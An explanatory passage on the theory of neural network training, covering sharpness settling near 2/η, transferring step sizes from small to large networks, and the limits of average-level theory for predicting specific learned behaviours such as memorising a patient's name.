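When researchers train typical networks with gradient descent on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value. A partial explanation is that the weights start to oscillate at this limit, which pushes the network towards regions where the loss is less sharply curved. Because researchers choose η before training, they can predict the approximate sharpness in the later stages of the run.

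The theory has also helped developers choose the step size for training. The best step size normally changes as a network gets wider, but theorists worked out how to rescale the network and its training so that the best value stays nearly constant. Developers can then find it on a small network and use it for a large one.

These successes concern the course of training as a whole. Simon and colleagues don't expect the theory to describe everything, since a map as detailed as the world would be as big as the world and of little use. They accept that learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, but hope that combining it with interpretability will answer them. Their list of ten open problems, which they expect a theory to solve within the next decade, includes predicting the power law's exponent in advance.

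The rule about 2/η holds whether the network is learning to recognise cats or to write insecure code, so a developer can't use it to find out which. Even a completely successful theory of averages might not predict whether a model will repeat a particular patient's name. That might depend on so many details of the data and their order that no forecast would take much less computation than the training itself. This hasn't been proved, but nobody has found a forecast that takes much less computation.
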